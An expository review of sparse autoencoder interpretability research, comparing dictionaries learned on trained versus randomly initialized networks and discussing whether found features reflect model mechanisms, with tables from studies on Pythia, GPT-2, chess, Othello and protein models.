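The coefficients are the same as before, and only the atoms have changed. For example, take the dictionary with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1.2 \\ 0.9 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

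The atoms become (0.5, 0.9), (−1.2, 0.3) and (−0.66, 0.78). The point (3, 4), which is 5 times the third atom, becomes (−3.3, 3.9), which is 5 times the new third atom. Anyone who could find the sparse code before the multiplication can still find it afterwards.

This fails if $W$ discards too much. A matrix with only one row would turn every atom into a single number, and nothing would distinguish one atom from another. With enough rows, a random matrix nearly always keeps sparse codes distinct, which is why sparse coding of randomly compressed photographs could still recover edge filters.

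Real networks also apply non-linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU preserves a code exactly if only one atom is active and its coefficient $c$ is positive, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cWa) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wa)$. With two active atoms, it preserves the code only approximately. In the example, ReLU turns the first two new atoms into (0.5, 0.9) and (0, 0.3), which add up to (0.5, 1.2). But a point that contains one of each becomes (−0.7, 1.2) after the multiplication and (0, 1.2) after ReLU.

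The input to a language model has an especially simple sparse code. The model gives each token a fixed vector, its embedding, so the input at each position has only one active atom, the token's own embedding. This is true even if the embeddings are random. Transformer layers only add to this vector, so the token's contribution stays in the sum, along with a mixture of contributions from earlier tokens. An SAE trained on a random transformer should therefore be able to find atoms for individual tokens.

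### Shuffled weights in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues found such atoms in 2023. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer transformer, which kept the distribution of the weights but destroyed their arrangement. Many latents of an SAE trained on the shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the team found no interpretations of them that made much sense.

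They concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the token distribution alone would have. They based this on their own reading of the latents, which they published for others to check.

### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, ran the comparison on deeper and much larger models. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with four altered versions:

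| Version | What changes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Gaussian noise replaces all the weights, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | The effect of everything learned except the scale of the weights |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | The same, but the token vectors at the input and output stay as trained | Whether trained token vectors are enough |
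| Step 0 | The model has the weights it had before training began | The effect of training as a whole, including changes in scale |
| Control | The weights are trained, but each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector | What the network and the SAE produce without consistent input |

The TopK SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions and used 32 latents for each token. Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a typical collection of language model training text. The SAEs covered every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest.

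They then drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent and was then used for the fuzzing test. The score is the probability that the model rates a passage with the right tokens marked above one with the wrong tokens marked, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Similar scores with and without training

In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The randomized versions scored relatively badly in the smallest models, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models grew. In the three smaller sizes, the scores of both versions declined in later layers, but in the 1-billion-parameter model they did not decline overall.

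The control has trained weights, yet descriptions of its latents score no better than chance. The three randomized versions have untrained layers but always give the same token the same vector. The score therefore seems to depend more on consistent input than on trained weights.

Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because larger SAEs can learn more specific latents. The largest SAEs had 262,144 latents, about five for every token in Pythia's vocabulary, while the smallest had 32,768, or less than one per token. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because changing the number of latents by a factor of eight on the 160-million-parameter model had little effect on the standard measures.

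The randomized versions are also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction. The usual test of whether an SAE's reconstruction preserves a model's predictions is uninformative here, because a random model predicts badly with or without the reconstruction.

The results held up when the researchers trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million. For the 1-billion-parameter model, they also trained very small SAEs, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. These reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but their latents were about as easy to explain, so a high score is little indication of how much of the activations a dictionary accounts for.

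### How many tokens a latent responds to

Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ even where the scores did not. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t .$$

It is zero for a latent that responds to only one token and increases as the activation spreads over more tokens. These are some of the latents they sampled from the largest model, with the entropies on their scale:

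| Latent's strongest examples | Version and layer | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kre" in names such as Kreber | Trained, 0 | 0.009 | 0.961 |
| The word "black" | Trained, 4 | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| Street numbers in European addresses | Trained, 16 | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Parts of actors' surnames | Trained, 20 | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| No clear pattern | Trained, 24 | 0.738 | 0.698 |
| No clear pattern | Control, 0 | 0.556 | 0.503 |
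| No clear pattern | Control, 4 | 0.609 | 0.565 |

Entropy increased with depth in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the randomized ones and did not rise in the same way, so their latents mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues list the strongest examples for nine randomly chosen latents from the randomized versions of the largest model, and each of these latents responds to a single token. One, from layer 20, responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

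High entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract, because the control also has high-entropy latents, which respond to many unrelated tokens. Trained and random models differ most clearly when entropy and the fuzzing score are considered together. In the randomized versions, latents that responded to more tokens were generally harder to explain. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate explanations, such as those for street numbers and surnames.

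The automatic explanations add noise to all these comparisons. The latent for "Kre" scored 0.961 even though its explanation described words that start with "Re" and suggest repetition. The explanation for "Stark" described people or entities with authority. In layer 28 of the trained model, all five examples for one latent come from passages about the company Procter & Gamble, but the explanation mentions only short fragments of words. That latent scored 0.713, and a better explanation would probably have raised the score. Such errors could hide some of the trained models' advantage, since a pattern that depends on context is easier to miss than a repeated token.

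### Single-token latents in trained models

A common reply to these results is that single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain, because the explanation only has to name the token and the test only has to check for it. Random networks preserve token identity, so their SAEs can score well without finding anything more complex. This reply fits the entropy results and is compatible with the conclusion of Heap and colleagues, who claim only that average scores can't establish that SAEs learn anything more from trained models.

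Single-token latents are also common in trained models, which narrows the gap between their average scores and those of random networks. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. In layer 8, well past the middle of the model, 76% of the latents responded to at least one token on its own. Some of the others did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents tended to have more interesting meanings.

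They explain this by two properties of the training data. First, recent tokens largely determine an activation. When they gave GPT-2 only the last three tokens of a text, its activations were generally close to those for the full text, even in later layers. Second, some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others. An SAE is trained to minimize its average error, and reconstructing the most common sequences well reduces that error most. Consistent with this, the SAEs reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones and used fewer latents for them.

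Dooms and Wilhelm then took the job of representing tokens away from the latents. They gave the SAE a table $L$ with one vector for each token $t$ and added that vector to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d + L(t).$$

Each vector in the table starts as the model's activation for its token alone, and training then adjusts it. The encoder is unchanged, so the latents only have to supply what the token's identity does not.

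On GPT-2, these SAEs achieved the same reconstruction with about 25% fewer active latents, and fewer than 5% of their latents responded to any single token. The researchers also rated 20 latents from each of several SAEs on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which SAE they came from. The average was 1.7 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 3.0 for one with the table. The sample is small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

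An SAE with a token table would allow a stricter comparison with random networks. If single-token latents account for the high scores on random models, the table should remove most of those latents from the random models, while the trained model should keep its contextual latents.

### Tests that a single token cannot pass

Board games offer a test that depends much less on token identity. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers from earlier work that predict moves in chess and Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, so they must keep track of the board position to predict legal moves well. The chess model's predictions are legal 99.8% of the time.

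The researchers checked whether SAE latents corresponded to facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess, there were 768 such facts, one for each of twelve kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. They used two measures:

- Coverage finds the latent that best detects each fact and averages these latents' F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1.
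- Board reconstruction selects latents that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games, then uses them to work out the positions in another 1,000 games.

These are the best results among the many SAEs they trained on each model's sixth layer:

| Game and measure | SAE, random weights | SAE, trained weights | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
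| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained with the correct answers. Its near-perfect results show that the SAEs missed some of the information in the activations.

The coverage scores for random weights overstate what those SAEs found. If a fact is true in 15% of positions, a latent that is active in every position has a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.26 even though it doesn't distinguish any position from another. The reconstruction score excludes such latents, and it was close to zero for the random networks.

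Heap and colleagues suggest that the data explain the contrast with their own results. In language, a word for a particular concept is usually rare, so sparse structure in the text tends to match meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. A random network could therefore preserve the sparse structure of the moves without producing latents that match concepts about the board.

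The difference between the two tests may matter more. No single move reveals whether there is a knight on f3, because a knight that arrived there may since have moved away or been captured. A latent that responds to one token therefore can't score well on the chess test, but it is close to ideal for the fuzzing test. The language results also diverged when Heap and colleagues looked at latents that cover many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues note that many latents from their trained models also reflect surface properties, such as whether particular tokens are present, which their measures don't reward.

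In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a transformer that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists mark features such as binding sites. In the trained model, up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept, with an F1 score above 0.5 in two separate sets of proteins. After they shuffled the model's weights, no latents matched a concept, but hundreds were strongly associated with individual amino acids, which are this model's equivalent of tokens.

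Simon and Zou's scoring was somewhat lenient. Swiss-Prot may mark a region hundreds of amino acids long, so they counted a region as found if the latent was active anywhere in it. For a latent that picked out two positions in one family of proteins, this rule raised the recall from 0.011 to 1. But they applied the same rule to the shuffled model, so it can't explain the difference between the two models.

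### Other ways to tell trained from random

Two studies from 2026 found differences between trained and random language models without relying on explanations of SAE latents. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw dimensions of a model's activations, with no SAE at all. The same search on randomly initialized copies of three recent models gave much lower scores:

| Model | Score, random weights | Score, trained weights | Features at or above the 0.75 threshold, random weights |
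|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

An unsupervised search of the random models found only one candidate feature. It responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which have no obvious common meaning. The random models still scored above 0.5, which is chance level. *The Signs Were Always There* attributes this to similarities between token embeddings that random projections preserve, as the linear argument predicts.

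These results are consistent with Heap and colleagues' findings. A network can represent a token's identity as a direction that mixes hundreds of dimensions. An SAE can find that direction, but a search through individual dimensions or small groups of them can't.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares how the atoms are arranged rather than what they mean. It uses two sets of dictionaries that the research group EleutherAI trained with the same recipe and data, one on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and one on a randomly initialized copy. The paper compares their leverage, which measures how much a dictionary depends on each atom to cover the space. In the random copy, leverage was nearly even across atoms, and the geometry stayed within 1% of its theoretical minimum. The trained model's dictionaries had higher values than the random copy's in all ten layers tested.

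SAE training therefore does not produce uneven leverage on every input. But uneven leverage does not show that the atoms are meaningful, and the evidence comes from a single pair of models. Trained and random networks also differ in how reproducible their atoms are between SAE training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Dictionaries trained on the inputs

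According to the linear argument, a random layer can preserve sparse structure. Heap and colleagues also considered whether random networks create sparse structure. In their simplest simulation, they drew three features from a distribution with a very long tail, so that usually at most one was large, and mapped them into two dimensions. The plotted points formed arms along the directions of the three features. After the data passed through a small random network with ReLU, the arms remained, with fewer points between them.

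A larger simulation used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs trained directly on these data recovered the true features almost perfectly, as long as the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. The researchers then trained SAEs on the outputs of a random two-layer network. The true features of these outputs are unknown, so the researchers measured how sparse a code could be for a given quality of reconstruction. As a control, they used Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation.

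Before passing through the random network, the data with sparse features could be coded much more sparsely than the Gaussian data. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, because even the Gaussian data could be coded fairly sparsely. The random network had apparently introduced sparse structure that was not in its input. But a code can be sparse without its atoms corresponding to anything in the original data, so this result can't explain latents that respond to recognizable words.

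Heap and colleagues repeated the procedure with vectors for real words, training SAEs on GloVe vectors and on Pythia's own token embeddings. The GloVe vectors allowed sparser codes than matching Gaussian data, though by a smaller margin than in the simulation. Passing either the GloVe vectors or the Gaussian data through a random network allowed even sparser codes. Each run used only one random seed. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure from their inputs or create it, and the two may well occur together.

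Training an SAE on word vectors comes close to the most direct baseline, a dictionary learned from the input without any transformer layers. Heap and colleagues used this SAE only to measure sparsity and reconstruction and did not score how interpretable its latents were, so we can't tell from their experiment how many of a language model's latents could have been found the same way in the word vectors alone. An SAE trained on word vectors also could not produce latents like the one for street numbers, because each token has the same vector in every sentence. A random transformer is in some ways a better baseline, since its attention layers add information about the surrounding tokens without having learned which of them matter.

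Research on single-cell foundation models, which learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells, suggests that the SAE itself needs a baseline. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026) compares SAE atoms with random directions whose negative values are set to zero. The random directions matched groups of genes in two standard databases of biological functions and pathways at least as often as the trained atoms did. When the researchers fitted the SAE again, fewer than 5% of its atoms reappeared under a strict similarity threshold.

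Genes with related functions tend to be active together, so even an arbitrary direction may pick out a recognizable group. Testing such directions differs from Simon and Zou's comparison, in which they randomized the network and then trained an ordinary SAE on it. It is closer to the work of Korznikov and colleagues, who fitted partly random dictionaries to trained language models. A match with known biology can therefore be good evidence that a protein model has learned something, but in a single-cell model it may be very weak evidence that the SAE has found the right atoms.

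## Whether the model uses the structure found in its activations

Comparisons with random networks show how much interpretable structure can come from text without training, but not what a trained network does with that structure. A direction can be present in the network's activations and have no effect on its output. In their 2025 Apollo Research post, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argued that dictionaries trained on one layer at a time will tend to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. They relied mainly on four small constructed examples.

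### Four ways to find the wrong features

Suppose a network computes $x + 2y$ from two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and every data point lies on the curve $y = x^2$. A sparse dictionary will cut the curve into segments, each with a clear description such as "$x$ is near 2 and $y$ is near 4". But the network does not use the curve in its computation. It turns (2, 4) into 10, and it would turn (2, 1), which never occurs in the data, into 4 in the same way. Real text contains far more regularities than a network of limited size can use, and many of the unused ones will remain in its activations.

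As a second example, an SAE might cover a curve in ten dimensions with 500 latents, while later layers use only 100 directions, spaced coarsely along most of the curve and very finely in a few places that matter. The activations don't show where those places are. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that an SAE trained on the input to GPT-2's first layer splits the curve that encodes each token's position in the text into separate latents.

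In the third case, a network represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use color and shape separately. The first coordinate is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for square and −1 for circle, so a red square is (1, 1). Separate atoms for "red" and "square" need two coefficients that add up to 2, whereas a diagonal atom for "red square" needs one coefficient of 1.41. Sparsity therefore favors four composite atoms, one for each kind of object.

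The last example is structure that a layer produces as a by-product of computing a function. If a layer approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them, activity in the nine directions perpendicular to the weight vector has no effect. A smaller case is two neurons that compute $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. An input of 3 gives the activations (3, 0), and −3 gives (0, 3). A sparse dictionary will have one atom for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Both are interpretable, but the network uses only their sum, which discards the sign. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect this to be worse in a layer that computes thousands of functions on overlapping groups of neurons. Many atoms would then seem related to some function without matching anything that later layers use.

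### How well the examples hold up

Several people who replied to the post thought the second and third examples were fairly harmless. If a dictionary has atoms for "red square" and "red circle", a researcher can study the effects of both and work out the effect of red. The reply in defense of the post was that the same argument works for individual neurons, which describe the activations with no error. If researchers need the later layers to regroup the atoms, then the activations alone were not enough. That seems right for understanding mechanisms. But one commenter answered that knowing which human concepts a model represents, even without knowing how it organizes them, is very different from not knowing the concepts at all. For someone who only wants to monitor a model, awkwardly grouped concepts may be good enough.

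An SAE won't necessarily learn composite atoms. If an input contains five features from one group and five from another, representing it takes 10 coefficients with separate atoms and 25 with pairwise composites, so an SAE should learn the separate atoms. Chughtai and Bushnaq's side also made this point. However, the network might still use the composites.

Intervening on an atom to see whether the output changes was the most common suggestion, but it is not a decisive test, because the atoms in all four examples can pass a simple deletion test. Each atom carries information that the network uses, but none of them is a unit of its computation. Deleting the atom for the curve segment near (2, 4) changes the output from 10 to 0. Deleting "red square" removes both the color and the shape, as its label predicts, and deleting "positive input" changes $|3|$ from 3 to 0. More specific interventions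 would expose some of the errors, but a researcher would have to know which direction to try. In the last example, moving from (3, 0) to (2, 1) leaves the output at 3.

The examples are therefore still valid objections to inferring a network's mechanism from a dictionary of its activations, but they don't show how often the problem arises in real models. The writers agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which is why the post's title includes "may be doomed". Paulo and Belrose reached a similar position from the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. They recommend treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not as a complete list of what the model uses.

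### Downstream effects in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues used a transformer with only one layer, so they could multiply an atom by the remaining weights to closely approximate how much it raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. Because SAE training ignores everything after the chosen layer, they could credit an atom's sensible effects on the output to the model rather than to the SAE.

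Researchers ran three tests on a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. First, they examined the latent's output weights and found that the tokens whose scores it raised most were mainly Arabic characters and fragments of them. Next, they subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Finally, they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the latent at its highest observed value, and the model generated text that matched the latent's description.

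To test many latents, the team had the language model Claude write explanations based only on when each latent was active. Claude then used each explanation to judge whether the latent would promote a token it had not seen before. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons (guessing would give 50%). The explanations contained no information about output weights, so this is good evidence that many latents have effects that fit their descriptions.

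Bricken and colleagues also replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072. These figures measure how complete the dictionary is, but not whether it divides the activations correctly, since a dictionary made of the layer's own neurons would preserve 100%.

Latents that are active on the same inputs can also differ in most of their output weights. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and found a latent in each that responds to an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and Bricken and colleagues think the other weights were mostly interference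 from overlapping directions. A latent's smaller output weights may therefore not mean much.

Interventions on deeper models give more mixed evidence. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, stable latents had a greater effect than less stable ones, which suggests that a latent's reproducibility is related to whether the model uses it. But Korznikov and colleagues could also edit facts with partly random dictionaries, so a successful edit is weak evidence that training found the right atoms.

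### One direction, several meanings

The text that researchers use to interpret a direction can also mislead them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Researchers who used only one of these corpora would have found a clear interpretation and been confident in it.

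The researchers then repeated this with 25 neurons, 33 random directions and four collections of text. Two annotators looked at ten sentences at a time without knowing whether they were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the random selections. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

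Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this to the geometry of the data. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the points furthest along a given direction lie in a different place for each collection. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the top ten for any direction tend to have something in common. People's readiness to see patterns adds to the effect. An arbitrary direction can therefore look meaningful even if the model doesn't use it.

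Some directions kept their meaning across the four collections. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of neuron–word pairs. It would happen by chance in about one in 60 pairs for a single collection, and in fewer than one in ten million for all four if the collections were independent. The most frequent examples were common words such as "can", "is" and "was".

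The study tested neurons and random directions, not sparse atoms. An SAE latent is inactive on most text, so an arbitrary pattern is less likely, but the same check would still be useful. Reading examples from across a latent's whole range of activation, as Bricken and colleagues did, also helps, unless all the examples come from one kind of text.

### The text used to train the dictionary

An SAE depends on a corpus in a second way, because its atoms are learned from the activations that the corpus produces. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that text unlike a model's training data leads to less reliable dictionaries. They had models generate text from an empty prompt, trained SAEs on it, and compared them with SAEs trained on collections of instructions and answers. The table shows the share of atoms that two SAEs with different seeds had in common, counting atoms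 as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

| Text used to train the SAEs | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Alpaca instructions | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Open-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| FLAN instructions | 0.61 | 0.13 |

For the larger model, the choice of text more than doubled the agreement. Agreement was only 0.23 with text generated by the smaller Pythia model, even though both models had learned from the same data. But in tests on five other models, SAEs trained on ordinary web text from The Pile, a large and varied collection, agreed slightly more in every case than SAEs trained on the model's own text. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models can do, so variety may matter more than whether the model wrote the text.

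The study compares seeds within each corpus, so it doesn't measure how much dictionaries from different corpora overlap. Chughtai and Bushnaq say that in their experience the latents depend heavily on the SAE's training text, but they give no figures. If they are right, this counts against any claim that an SAE lists the model's features, because the model's weights are the same whatever text it processes.

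### Training dictionaries on the model's output

One remedy is to reward a dictionary for preserving the model's behavior instead of its activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted an SAE into GPT-2, passed its reconstruction through the remaining layers, and trained it with the loss

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \varphi\,\|f(x)\|_1 .$$

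Here $y$ is the original model's next-token distribution, $\hat y$ is the distribution with the SAE inserted, and the KL divergence measures how much they differ. The coefficient $\varphi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. GPT-2's weights stay fixed.

This loss allows a kind of cheating, because the reconstruction could reach the right output through computations that GPT-2 doesn't normally perform. There were signs of this. The activations in later layers differed considerably from the originals, and SAEs with different seeds learned quite different atoms. A second version therefore also had to reproduce the activations of all later layers, which largely solved both problems. These are three SAEs from the middle of the model that harmed its predictions by similar amounts:

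| Training target | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations (standard) | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the new SAEs to preserve the same behavior, and the new SAEs were no harder to interpret. Some of the standard SAE's extra latents draw distinctions that may matter little to the output. For example, it had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "posted by", while the third SAE's latents for "by" and "from" covered a broad range of contexts. The standard SAE also missed some things that the third SAE captured. It had only 2 latents in a cluster that mostly responds to the boundary between two documents, while the third SAE had 48.

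Braun and colleagues also found a clear case of structure that the model barely uses, though a standard SAE devoted many latents to it. In layer 10 of GPT-2, the direction of greatest variance is almost exactly the direction of the enormous activations at the first position of every text. The standard SAE reproduced this direction faithfully at all positions, and 593 of its latents formed a cluster pointing away from it. The corresponding SAE trained on the output and later layers had only 2 latents in that cluster. When they replaced the value along this direction with one from another text at every position except the first, GPT-2's predictions hardly changed. The KL divergence was 0.01, lower than for any other of the top 30 principal components.

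A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input through a sparse set of latents, so it describes what the layer does and not just what it contains. But it can still divide a curve into segments that play no part in the layer's computation, as Chughtai and Bushnaq's side accepted in the discussion.

### Decomposing the weights

A more radical option is to decompose the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores mechanisms in the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a more practical one in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a third version to a complete language model with four layers and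 67 million parameters.

The method writes each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each part measures how far the activations point along $v_c$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. A second network estimates each part's importance for every token as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by a factor $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same. An unimportant part, with $g_c = 0$, can therefore be removed, kept in full or scaled to anything in between.

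Allowing any combination of deletions is much stricter than deleting all the unimportant parts at once. If one part adds 5 to some score and another subtracts 5, deleting both leaves the score unchanged, but deleting either one alone changes it by 5, so the method has to count both as important. To enforce this, it searches for the combination of deletions that does the most damage and trains against it.

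The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. When Bushnaq and colleagues made between half and four times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). The transcoders trained for comparison kept using nearly all their available latents, splitting broad ones into narrower ones. The new method also preserved predictions better at a given sparsity, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective.

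Its most distinctive result concerns attention layers, which move information between positions and have been hard to break down with SAEs and transcoders. Each attention layer consists of several units called heads, and researchers often credit a single head with attending to the previous token. In this model, one pair of parts, spread across several heads, was responsible for attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed that attention in every head where it had been substantial. A dictionary for one head's activations could easily miss such a mechanism.

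The parts are still an incomplete account of the model. With only the parts rated as important for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Its resistance to harmful deletions was also limited. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination of deletions, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance is necessary, but expect that much more is possible.

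The data still affect the result, because the method measures importance on particular texts. According to a reply in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would have trouble separating mechanisms that are always used together. Its preference for few active parts could also bring back the problem of color and shape. If a matrix passes both coordinates on unchanged, two parts aligned with the diagonals reproduce it exactly. A red square needs only one of these parts, whereas every object would need both if color and shape had separate parts.

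### Structure can be inherited and still used

A model can use structure that comes from the data, as one of Bricken and colleagues' latents shows. The latent responds to single digits in base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The program that splits text into tokens joins neighboring digits, so "89" becomes one token, and a token that contains only "8" is never followed by another digit. The latent gives digits much lower output weights than a similar latent for base64 letters does, which improves the model's prediction of the next token.

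That regularity comes entirely from how the text was prepared, and a table of neighboring tokens would contain it. The model still uses it, as expected, because training rewards whatever helps predict the next token. The same could be true of the circle of months or of the single-token latents that also appear in random networks.

The direction of greatest variance in layer 10 of GPT-2 reflects how the network treats the first position more than any topic in the text, yet its value at other positions hardly affects the output. Networks can also build structure that they need when the data contain no correlations to copy. For example, Prieto and colleagues' network arranged numbers in circles to add them.

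An experiment could address both questions for the same atoms. Researchers could learn a dictionary from token embeddings or a random network, match its atoms to those of an SAE for the trained model, and compare the effects of deleting matched and unmatched atoms from the trained model's activations. If deleting the matched atoms had larger effects, much of the structure the model uses would be available without training.
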